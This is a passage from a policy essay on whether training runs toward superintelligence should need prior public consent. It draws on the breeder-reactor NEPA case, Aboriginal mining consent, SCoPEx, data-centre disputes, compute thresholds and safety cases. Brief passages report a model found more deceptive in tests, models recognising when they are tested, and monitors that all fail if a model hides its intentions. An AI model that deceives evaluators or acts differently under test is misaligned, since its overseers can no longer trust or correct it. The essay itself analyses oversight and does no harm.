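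An obvious objection to seeking consent this early is that people would have almost nothing to be informed about. A research aim may fit into one sentence, and nobody can assess the effects of a system that nobody knows how to build. A rule that a majority must agree before a scientist may pursue a question would also be hard to reconcile with the freedom needed for scientific research, which parties to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights have undertaken to respect. Once researchers publish a method, nobody can take it back, so a late refusal achieves little. An early refusal in one country may also achieve little if researchers in another find the same thing.

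These objections are strong against requiring consent for a mathematician's curiosity-driven research, but much weaker against requiring it for a state project with a budget, a timetable and a product in view. In 1973 a US court had to decide at what point research becomes a project of that kind.

### The breeder reactor case

The US Atomic Energy Commission was developing the liquid metal fast breeder, a reactor that turns common uranium into plutonium and so produces more fuel than it uses. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, federal agencies must publish a detailed statement of the environmental effects of their major actions. The Commission accepted that it had to publish one for each test facility and demonstration plant, but resisted doing so for the programme as a whole. Its lawyers argued that the programme was still too remote and speculative to assess.

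The trial judge described the difficulty well, although he ruled for the Commission. Everyone agreed that no impact statement was due when the work had got no further than E = mc². One was certainly due long before a thousand breeder reactors stood across the country. He asked at what point between the two it became due.

In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), the D.C. Circuit considered when an agency must write its environmental impact statement for a new technology. The court reasoned that a statement written in the early stages of research can offer only guesswork, while one written after the technology is commercially proven will be thorough and accurate but too late to affect the decision. It saw a new technology as a capital investment. Once somebody has paid to make it work, the money already spent creates pressure to use it. The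 court set four questions for judging when the statement is due. They transfer easily to AI, though the answers in the right-hand column are an analogy and no court has given them.

| The court's question | The breeder programme in 1973 | A programme aimed at superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the technology to prove commercially feasible, and how soon? | President Nixon had promised a working demonstration plant by 1980 | Several companies pursue it openly, and forecasts of the date differ by decades |
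| How much do people know about its effects and the alternatives? | The Commission had estimates of waste per plant and of the number of plants through 2000 | Developers can estimate power and water, but not what the system could do |
| Which commitments can nobody reverse, and which options do they close? | More than $100 million a year, which had slowed work on rival reactor designs | Published methods, and chips and buildings that could serve other kinds of AI |
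| How severe would the effects be? | Waste that stays dangerous for hundreds of years | Some researchers fear human extinction, and others expect mostly benefits |

For the breeder, every answer favoured requiring a statement, and the court ordered one for the whole programme. It was especially unimpressed by the argument that the programme's environmental effects could not be forecast. The Commission had already published a cost-benefit analysis that ran past the year 2000 and had used its forecasts to win money from Congress. The judges thought environmental forecasts of the same quality were good enough for planning. An AI company that tells investors what its future models will earn, but tells the public that their effects are unknowable, is open to the same objection.

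For AI, the second question has the weakest answer. The court did not accept uncertainty as an excuse for silence, because one purpose of an impact statement is to identify what is unknown. That reasoning works less well for consent than for a report, because a people that agrees to something unknown accepts a risk, which reading a report does not involve. Consent at this stage would therefore have to cover only the research and leave the use of its results for later.

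The most useful part of the judgment may be the court's idea that agencies with long technology programmes should check regularly, perhaps every year, whether a statement is due, and give written reasons if they decide it is not. Applied to consent, this would remove the need to identify a project's first day. Instead, there would be an annual duty to explain why consent is not yet due, and outsiders could challenge the explanation.

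But the case was about disclosure. The plaintiffs had not asked the court to stop the programme, and the judges said they were not questioning its wisdom. They quoted a commentator who thought the basic question was whether the public would be willing to take on the risks for the benefits, and they replied that NEPA answers this question by requiring full disclosure. That answer is thin, because people can learn what risks they are being asked to bear without agreeing to bear them. Congress eventually refused by ending funding for the demonstration plant at Clinch River in Tennessee in 1983, after the government had spent more than a billion dollars on it.

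### Denying that there is a programme

The Council on Environmental Quality, the federal body that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), first used guidelines to require agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before research reached a stage of investment "likely to determine subsequent development or restrict later alternatives" (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). Its rules still had almost the same wording four decades later (Council on Environmental Quality, 2012), but it withdrew all its NEPA rules in 2025.

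The U.S. Supreme Court moved the other way in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). Environmental groups wanted an environmental impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains, which covers parts of four states. The D.C. Circuit had used a four-part test, almost identical to the one from the breeder case, to decide when officials who were only "contemplating" a regional plan had to start preparing a statement. The Supreme Court rejected the test, writing that the statute "mentions nothing about a balancing of factors". It held that an agency must have a statement ready when it makes a recommendation or report on a proposal. There was no regional proposal, so there was nothing to analyse. The Environmental Law Reporter's *NEPA Off the Top* (1976) described the ruling as a blow to attempts to bring environmental concerns deeper into policy making.

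Justice Marshall, in partial dissent, argued that the majority had barred courts from stepping in until it was too late for a good remedy. He thought early review mattered because officials are more receptive before they have made up their minds. The majority was right that a court needs something definite to review, but Marshall was right that this lets officials settle a great deal before they call anything a proposal.

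The two cases differ in whether the government accepted that it had a programme, which matters for AI. As the Environmental Law Reporter's *Comprehensive Planning Under NEPA* pointed out while the coal case was still before the lower courts, everyone in the breeder case accepted that a single federal programme existed, and the parties argued only about when it was ripe for review. In the coal case, the government denied that it had a programme at all. The Commission could hardly have denied having a breeder programme, because it had published a ten-volume plan for it.

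Research with no such plan is even easier to classify as less than a project. In the D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng* (1987), campaigners wanted a programme-wide statement on the Department of Agriculture's research into animal productivity. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case, the Department owed no statement because its decision to focus research on faster-growing, larger and more productive animals was not a proposal. By the same reasoning, a decision to work towards more general AI would probably not be a proposal either. In any case, NEPA binds federal agencies, and companies do most of the AI research in question.

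A rule that requires consent for a research programme has to define one without relying on the developer's description. A budget above a set size, a dedicated team and a stated goal would be better evidence than the developer's label, though a company could still avoid these criteria by spreading the work across departments. Even with such criteria, NEPA would not be a consent law. According to *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026), no court challenge to the substance of an agency's decision has ever succeeded under the Act.

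### Exploration and mining in the Northern Territory

Australia has tried both letting one early consent cover what follows and requiring a second. Under the Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976, a company needed the agreement of the traditional owners, through their land council, before it could explore Aboriginal land for minerals, and again before it could mine what it found. The government could override a refusal only by declaring that the national interest required the project.

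In 1987 the federal parliament changed this, and the owners now decide once, at the exploration stage. If they agree, they can still negotiate the terms of any later mine, with arbitration if the talks fail, but they cannot refuse the mine. If they do not agree, the company must wait five years before applying again.

Mining companies objected to the second decision because exploration is expensive and usually finds nothing. If a search costs 10 and has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a deposit worth 400, the company gains 20 − 10 = 10 on average. If it expects the owners to refuse half of the mines, the average gain falls to 0, and if it expects more refusals, it will not explore. A second decision also lets the owners bargain when they know what the deposit is worth and the company has already spent its money.

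However, nobody at the exploration stage knows whether there is ore, where it lies, or whether miners would dig a pit or a shaft. The owners therefore have to decide about the mine with less information than the company would accept before investing in it. A sensible owner who would happily let geologists look around may refuse them if agreeing to drilling also means agreeing to the mine. In terms of the earlier stopping example, the chance of stopping a bad project after the first phase has fallen to almost nothing.

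Hill and colleagues would side with the 1976 version, since a developer who has consent for one stage must obtain it again for the next. A single consent covering both an AI research programme and whatever came out of it would follow the 1987 version, though much more would be unknown when consent was given. It would suit developers for the same reason the 1987 version suited the mining companies.

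However, the second decision protects people less in AI than in mining. When owners refuse a mine, the ore stays in the ground, and the geologist's map is of little use to anyone without access to the land. When a public refuses to let a company apply a new training method, the method still exists, and the people who know it can change employers. Much of the value of AI research is in the discovery itself. This is a good reason to take the early decision more seriously than the mining precedent would suggest, even though people have less information when they make it.

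### A balloon that would have released nothing

In 2021 a research group at Harvard planned to fly a balloon from the Esrange space centre near Kiruna, in the Saami homeland in northern Sweden. The project, SCoPEx, was meant to study whether reflective particles in the stratosphere could cool the planet by sending some sunlight back into space. The Kiruna flight would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles. A later flight would have released a kilogram or two of mineral dust.

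In February 2021, the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, objected in a letter co-signed by Swedish environmental groups. The signatories found it remarkable that the researchers had arranged flights with the Swedish Space Corporation without any dialogue with the Saami people or Swedish civil society. They objected to the technology rather than the balloon, arguing that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and would weaken the will to cut emissions, and they opposed any steps towards it. The project's advisory committee then recommended postponing the flight until there had been proper public engagement in Sweden, and the flight did not take place. Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024.

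Under the harm test, the Saami had no claim to be asked, because the flight could not hurt them or anyone else. They objected to a direction of research at a step that was harmless in itself, as people demanding consent to an AI research programme usually would. Training a small model to test a new method is about as safe as flying an empty balloon. The argument for asking anyway is that finding the method may be the hard part of building a dangerous system.

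The refusal held because the researchers chose to respect it. They had an advisory committee and a university's reputation to protect, while others interested in the same technology did not. In 2022 Make Sunsets, a small American start-up, launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico without asking the Mexican government. In January 2023 Mexico announced a ban on such experiments in response. A community's refusal may therefore stop careful researchers first. It may also prevent them from finding out that a technology is too dangerous to use, which in AI would mean losing some safety research along with other work.

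The Saami had a strong claim to refuse a launch from their own territory, but a weaker claim to decide for everybody whether scientists should study sunlight reflection, since people in hotter and poorer countries may have more to gain from the answer. The same question of who is entitled to refuse would arise if one people refused an AI research programme for the whole world.

### Restricting research itself

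The most detailed proposal to stop AI at the research stage comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the limit on training a solid start but says more is needed because better algorithms and hardware keep making it easier to build something dangerous.

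The research article in the full text of the *International Agreement* (2025) covers improvements to general-purpose training methods that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or drastically cut the computing power needed to reach it. It also covers methods for training outside monitored facilities, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. An international body would sort this research into "Controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "Banned" work, which they would have to prevent. States could not fund, host, teach or publish banned work. Research for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

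Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They support it here mainly because, by one estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need only 1/243 of the original amount after five years, and within a decade or so the dangerous work might fit on ordinary consumer computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. There might be little warning of the next jump. Somebody might also succeed with an approach unlike today's deep learning that needs far less computing power.

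If this argument is right, refusing becomes harder as research continues. A public that allows the research, expecting to refuse the big training run later, may find that a much smaller run is now enough. If the cost has fallen by a factor of 243, hundreds of organisations may be able to do what one company could do before, and a refusal would have to hold against all of them. The argument depends on the trend continuing, and the factor of three is an average over past years.

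It is much harder to say which research to restrict. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper about machine translation, so a regulator applying the treaty's exemption for particular purposes might have allowed the work. The drafters partly anticipate this problem. Each state would need a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, and the international body could redraw the boundaries. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is broader, which avoids some of the ambiguity. Its Article VIII includes any work on AI approaches beyond machine learning in restricted research. That would be easier to apply but would also catch many harmless projects.

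Enforcement would cover researchers as well as computing hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, which they think is few enough for governments to track what a good share of them are doing. The treaty text allows interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Its drafters cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even in private. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the US Supreme Court never ruled on whether this rule is constitutional. A milder precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

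The treaty would be a safety limit, and its drafters do not present it as a consent procedure. Scher and colleagues quote the *Statement on Superintelligence*, including its demand for public buy-in, and say that their report shows what the prohibition it calls for could look like. But the public's agreement is not among the conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions. Those conditions are a long record of success in making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, a consensus that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project. World leaders might add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

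A less drastic way for a consent rule to protect freedom of research is to separate inquiry from organised programmes. A government can decline to fund a line of work, or require public agreement before a large, dedicated programme starts, without forbidding anyone to think about the subject or publish on it. This would leave most university work untouched, but also much of the gradual progress that worries Scher and colleagues, since many small improvements come from people working on other things. Anyone who accepts their forecast of the danger will find the compromise inadequate, while those who don't will find it easier to defend than interviews with researchers about their private work.

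### Whether to pursue general AI at all

In *AGI and Democracy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former Biden White House adviser Alex Pascal first ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that matches or beats the median human at any cognitive task. The paper's cover is dated March 2023, but they evidently wrote it in early 2024. AGI in this sense is a lower bar than superintelligence, so a decision about whether to allow it would be due sooner.

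Lazar and Pascal start from the idea that in a democracy the people are sovereign and govern together as equals. They argue that AGI would reshape the economy, politics and culture for everyone, and that a few people at a few companies are currently choosing whether to build it. A company board cannot represent all the people whose lives would change. Most public debate concerns guardrails, the rules for developing AGI safely, and assumes that somebody will develop it. Lazar and Pascal also want a "greenlight", a democratic decision on whether to develop it at all. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can hold back a technology.

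They also argue that AGI could erode democracy even if it worked perfectly and did whatever people asked. It would be better than most people at designing and enforcing rules, so institutions would be tempted to hand it more and more of the work of governing, and eventually the choice of priorities. People would be giving up democracy without anyone seizing power. If this is right, evidence that a system is safe would not settle whether to build it, and the public could reasonably refuse a project even if every engineer considered it controllable.

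Lazar and Pascal's claim that it is "self-evidently undemocratic" for companies to pursue such a technology on their own is too quick. Companies developed the smartphone without a vote, and it changed a great many lives. Liberal democracies deliberately leave much of life, including research, outside the reach of majorities. The case for treating AGI differently has to rest on disputed predictions about its scale and its threat to self-government. The cloning example is also weaker than it looks, because few investors ever stood to make a fortune from cloning people.

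Lazar and Pascal's distinction between democratic inputs and democratic control is more convincing. A company that invites the public to comment has already decided which questions are open. The distinction matches the one between consultation and consent in the law on Indigenous peoples, although they are writing about citizens in general and do not rely on FPIC. They do not say which body would give approval or what it would have to know. Something like the Finnish decision-in-principle would suit such an approval. It would come late for today's companies, which announced the aim years ago, but still early for a government considering its own programme or a public investment in another's.

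### The computing build-out

Public authorities have the most say over AI when companies want to build data centres. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment that year, up 77% on the year before. Much of that is for data centres and the chips inside them.

Spending on this scale affects every later decision. Lazar and Pascal predict that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, that money will determine its agenda whatever its legal structure. The D.C. Circuit said much the same about reactors, but a data centre, unlike a reactor, has other uses. The spending pushes companies to sell a lot of AI, and it pushes them towards superintelligence only to the extent that they expect it to be more profitable than the alternatives. That push may be considerable if lenders financed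 a data centre because they expected ever more capable models. If the public wants a free choice later, it should find out what lenders expected when they made the loans.

Communities have refused data centres, usually over water and electricity. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a proposed data-centre complex. Annexation would have given the complex access to city water. The developer then pursued the site outside the city limits. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they strained its power supply, and resumed approvals in 2022 under stricter conditions. Refusals like these work well against local harms but do little to limit AI development itself, because a company that loses one site can usually find another.

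FPIC sometimes applies to a data centre directly rather than by analogy. The territories that the UN Declaration protects can extend far beyond a reserve. In January 2025 the chief of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation wrote an open letter to the premier of Alberta, objecting that nobody had consulted his people about Wonder Valley, a huge data centre complex that the investor Kevin O'Leary wants to build on Treaty 8 territory. The International Indian Treaty Council has made a similar complaint about the centre planned near Edmonton. Canada's parliament passed a law in 2021 to bring federal law into line with the Declaration, but Alberta, which controls much of the permitting, has no equivalent.

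In such cases, consent is fairly clearly needed before the province allocates the land or the water, and well before construction. Hill and colleagues also advise that, if building has already begun, communities can tell the developer it is not following acceptable practice, try to stop construction, insist that it continue only with their consent, or negotiate changes and benefits. These are sensible fallbacks, but consent obtained after building has begun would no longer be prior.

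### Agreeing to a building and agreeing to a model

Suppose a community agrees to a data centre, freely and well in advance. Two years later, the operator uses it to train a model far more capable than any before. Has the community consented to that training?

On the usual understanding of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), a community that agreed to a data centre has not consented to the AI training done there unless the operator told it about the training. Hill and colleagues suggest asking a developer what the project will do and what will happen if its design changes. For a data centre, an honest answer to the first question would include the kind of computing, but neighbours often cannot even learn who the customer is. In Tucson, county officials had signed non-disclosure agreements, and local reporters identified Amazon's cloud business as the intended user. The operator may also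 change tenants. Hill and colleagues say that a new developer should keep its predecessor's promises, but this helps only if those promises covered the use of the machines.

In the United States, at least, an environmental review of the building is unlikely to fill the gap. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that courts owe agencies substantial deference in these reviews. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that an agency need not analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review, or outside the agency's control. A federal agency reviewing a power line to a data centre could probably leave out what the data centre will be used to train. The judges in the breeder reactor case, by contrast, had treated the development of a technology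 as an action with effects of its own.

A community could try to use its agreement to limit what the machines do. It might accept a centre that runs existing models for customers and reserve a separate decision on training new ones. According to the commentary on the draft treaty, training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Installing slow network cables therefore in effect limits the chips to running models, and an inspector can check the cables. This limit would weaken if researchers found good ways to train over slow connections, though the treaty would restrict that research. It would also do little about risks from models that are already dangerous to run.

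Planning authorities may lack the legal power to impose such a condition, since their rules concern land, noise, traffic and water. A people negotiating its own agreement under FPIC can refuse for any reason, so it can ask for any term. This gives some Indigenous nations a bargaining position over AI training that most city councils don't have.

Even a perfect agreement of this kind would cover only one site and record only the neighbours' consent. They can accept the loss of their river water, but they have no authority to accept, on behalf of people in other countries, any risks from a model trained there. They would also represent those people poorly, because they were paid for the land.

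## Consent before a large training run

A large training run is the easiest stage of AI development to treat as a project, because it has a start date, an approved budget, a building and reserved chips. Anyone with the plan can also work out the run's size in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their working speed and by the length of the run.

Suppose a developer reserves 25,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second and runs at 40% of that in practice, so the training run will use about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer knows this figure long before the run starts, because it had to book the chips. A parliament or a community could therefore vote on a specific run with a set date, and if it refused, the developer could use the chips for something else.

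### Rules that depend on size

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the size of a training run to identify models that may pose "systemic risk". MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would use run size to decide which runs to ban. In its March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, proposed fixed caps on run size in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

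| Rule or proposal | Size of run | What happens to the run |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring by the treaty's authorities |
| | Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer must notify the European Commission |
| 2023 letter | "More powerful than GPT-4" | Developer should pause for at least six months |
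| Aguirre's caps | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Banned until an international agreement raises the cap |

None of the four makes a run wait for the public's agreement.

Scher and colleagues set the treaty's limits low on purpose, because nobody knows how large a run has to be before its result is dangerous, and they think too high a limit could do enormous damage. Their ban would have covered some models that anyone can now download. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the 40% rate above, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so secretly breaking the ban would be hard. They would need only 18 days to reach 10²², so it might not be hard to skip the approval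 secretly.

The approvals would come from a coalition whose executive council starts with two members, the United States and China. Other peoples would have a say only through their governments, and perhaps only a small one.

The AI Act requires much less. A developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model passes 10²⁵ FLOP or after it becomes known that the model will. The run in the example would pass that threshold on its twelfth day. If the company approved the run on 1 March and started it on 2 March, it could notify the Commission on 15 March, after the model had passed the threshold, and still meet the two-week limit. The Commission can later restrict a model's sale in Europe, but it cannot refuse the run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets EU and Californian rules, applies its risk processes to released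 models and, in some cases, to models used internally. An American executive order of October 2023 required reports on planned runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The 2023 letter is now mostly of historical interest. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major laboratory announced a pause. Its threshold, GPT-4, was also hard to apply because OpenAI had not published the model's size. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, and they objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". A government could meet this demand for public authority over AI without asking the public about any particular run.

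Aguirre would cap the computation used to run a model, at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, as well as the computation used to train it. This closes a gap in the other rules, because a developer can often get better answers from the same model by letting it compute longer on each question. As in the draft treaty, governments would decide when to relax the limits.

A government could also let every run start and keep only a power to stop it. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill of this kind, which later leaked. To halt a run, the US government would have to prove an imminent risk in a single federal court and show that nothing milder would work. The order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. If Wiblin, who is a critic of the bill, describes it correctly, one order could cover half of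 the 90-day run in the example. The burden of proof would fall on whoever wants to stop the run, the reverse of the position after a refusal under FPIC.

### What a developer can know beforehand

Consent has to be informed, and developers can forecast one result of a run very well. In pretraining, the first large run, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) falls smoothly as the run gets bigger. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and in their fit ten times as much compute lowered the error by about 11%. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from trial models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

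Particular abilities are much harder to forecast. OpenAI's researchers also predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems, but as an example of an ability that was hard to predict, they gave a reasoning test on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Part of the difficulty is that steady improvement on individual steps can look like a sudden leap on the whole task. If a task takes 50 correct steps in a row and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it finishes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰, which is 0.5% when *p* is 0.9 and about 60% when *p* is 0.99. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported leaps come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. They are probably right, but that doesn't help people deciding about a run, who want to know whether the model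 will be able to finish a task such as breaking into a hospital's network.

The forecasts from 2025 erred in both directions. In a discussion OpenAI published that April, researchers who had trained GPT-4.5 described improvements they could not have listed in advance. That month, Meta announced its largest Llama 4 model while it was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had delayed the model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

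The most detailed evidence dates from November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal error figures. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives them as log-perplexity, which is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in a test text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model's score is *L*, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right tokens is e^(−*L*). The third column shows this mean, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

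| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | "Transformative", but he does not know what |

The typical probability rises by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved open problems. Pachocki wrote that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear at which score. thezvi also doubts how much of the jump in mathematics the lower score explains, since everything else about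 the models was improving too.

Pachocki expects that as scores approach 0.70, today's methods of checking a model's behaviour will work less well and models will recognise more often that they are being tested. A developer seeking consent could therefore truthfully tell the public that it expects important new abilities from its next run, cannot name them, and expects to be worse at inspecting the result.

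The effects of reinforcement learning (RL) are even harder to predict, because the error score does not reflect them. For example, training a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its log-perplexity. More training can also make a model worse. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release, was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor.

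### Consent to something unpredictable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, concludes that nobody can give informed consent to superintelligence. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said of the world's eight billion people, "They cannot consent because they don't know what's going to happen." He compared the problem to playing chess against a much stronger player. He can predict that he will lose, but he cannot predict the other player's moves, because if he could he would be just as strong.

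*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) mentions prominent researchers who regard building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition. Yampolskiy holds that even a unanimous vote in favour would not be valid consent, because the voters would not know what they were agreeing to.

The chess example suggests a reply. People happily play opponents whose moves they cannot predict, because the worst that can happen is that they lose the game. They consent to the rules and the stakes. Similarly, a volunteer in the first human trial of a drug cannot know its effects, since the purpose of the trial is to discover them, and US research rules provide for telling volunteers that some risks may be unforeseeable. The volunteer agrees to a maximum dose, a schedule of checks, and conditions under which the doctors will stop, and keeps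 the right to leave.

A public could agree to a training run on similar terms, such as a maximum amount of compute, no internet connection, tests at fixed points, and a list of findings that would end the run. OpenAI has adopted some similar rules for itself. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) endorses training frontier models without live internet access. The monitoring system described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI can relax these rules when it likes, but if they were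 terms of consent, it would have to ask the public again first.

Stopping rules work only if there is time to see the results of one step before taking the next. In a London drug trial in March 2006, six healthy men received the antibody TGN1412 about ten minutes apart, at a small fraction of the dose that had been safe in animals. All six became critically ill, and the last man had already received his dose when the first showed symptoms. An expert group later recommended leaving enough time between volunteers to see how each one reacted. A training run would similarly have to halt at each test point until the results are in. That is expensive because thousands of chips may stand idle, so a developer will be tempted to keep training while it waits.

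A harder problem is that the safeguards may fail together. If three monitors each miss one dangerous act in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same act only once in a thousand times. If they miss it for the same reason, such as the model having learned to hide its intentions, all three will miss it one time in ten. Rost argues that institutions governing alongside a superintelligence would face a related problem. Checks that are independent when the governors are only somewhat better informed than the governed begin to fail together when the gap is enormous, because each relies on the same human capacity for oversight.

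Yampolskiy compares a permanent guarantee of control over something smarter than humans to a perpetual motion machine, and thinks that a single mistake could be impossible to recover from. The reply from drug trials works for a model that could do only limited damage if it escaped its restrictions. For superintelligence, it works only if the restrictions hold, and he denies that they will. If Pachocki is right that inspection will get harder, relying on the restrictions will become riskier with each run.

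Even if Yampolskiy is right that people can't validly consent to a project they don't understand, they can still refuse it because they don't understand it. His argument would therefore turn a requirement of prior consent into a ban that lasts until somebody can say what superintelligence would do. This is close to the condition of scientific consensus in the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

### When size stops tracking ability

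A consent rule based on the size of a training run may not cover the right runs. In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, judged that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. OpenAI had focused more on post-training, where extra compute was producing larger gains. A rule requiring consent whenever a developer's run was larger than its last one would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

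Pachocki's figures also support this. thezvi interprets them as showing that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. But Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the graph is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test text is fairly small.

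Efficiency gains also weaken any fixed compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If that continues, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP, the level below which their treaty requires no approval, could match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today, the level at which the ban begins. They would restrict research to slow these gains and would allow the limits to change. To hold ability constant at that rate, though, the limits would have to fall by two-thirds every year, and people would have to vote on smaller and smaller runs that look increasingly harmless.

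A compute threshold can also cover too many models. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and many of them could do little that earlier models could not. If the public had to consent to each one, most people would soon stop reading the proposals.

A consent requirement could depend on a measure closer to a model's ability than the size of its training run. Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf that September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that the company wanted Congress to adopt mandatory safety rules based on capability. Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measures. But as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out, developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, and Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. Microsoft's head of AI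 objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's published scores also come from a test on its own private code, so an outsider could not reproduce them without the company's help.

Outsiders can check the size of a training run from its chips and electricity before the model exists. Large size is still probably the best single signal that a developer should have to obtain consent. But small size does not reliably show that consent is unnecessary, so a consent rule should not exempt a run for that reason alone.

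### Safety cases and the people who approve them

OpenAI has also proposed a requirement that doesn't depend on the size of the training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

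*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes a procedure in which OpenAI's own staff would decide whether a training run goes ahead. After the training team has written its case, a colleague looks for weaknesses in it, writes a dissent and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to verify them.

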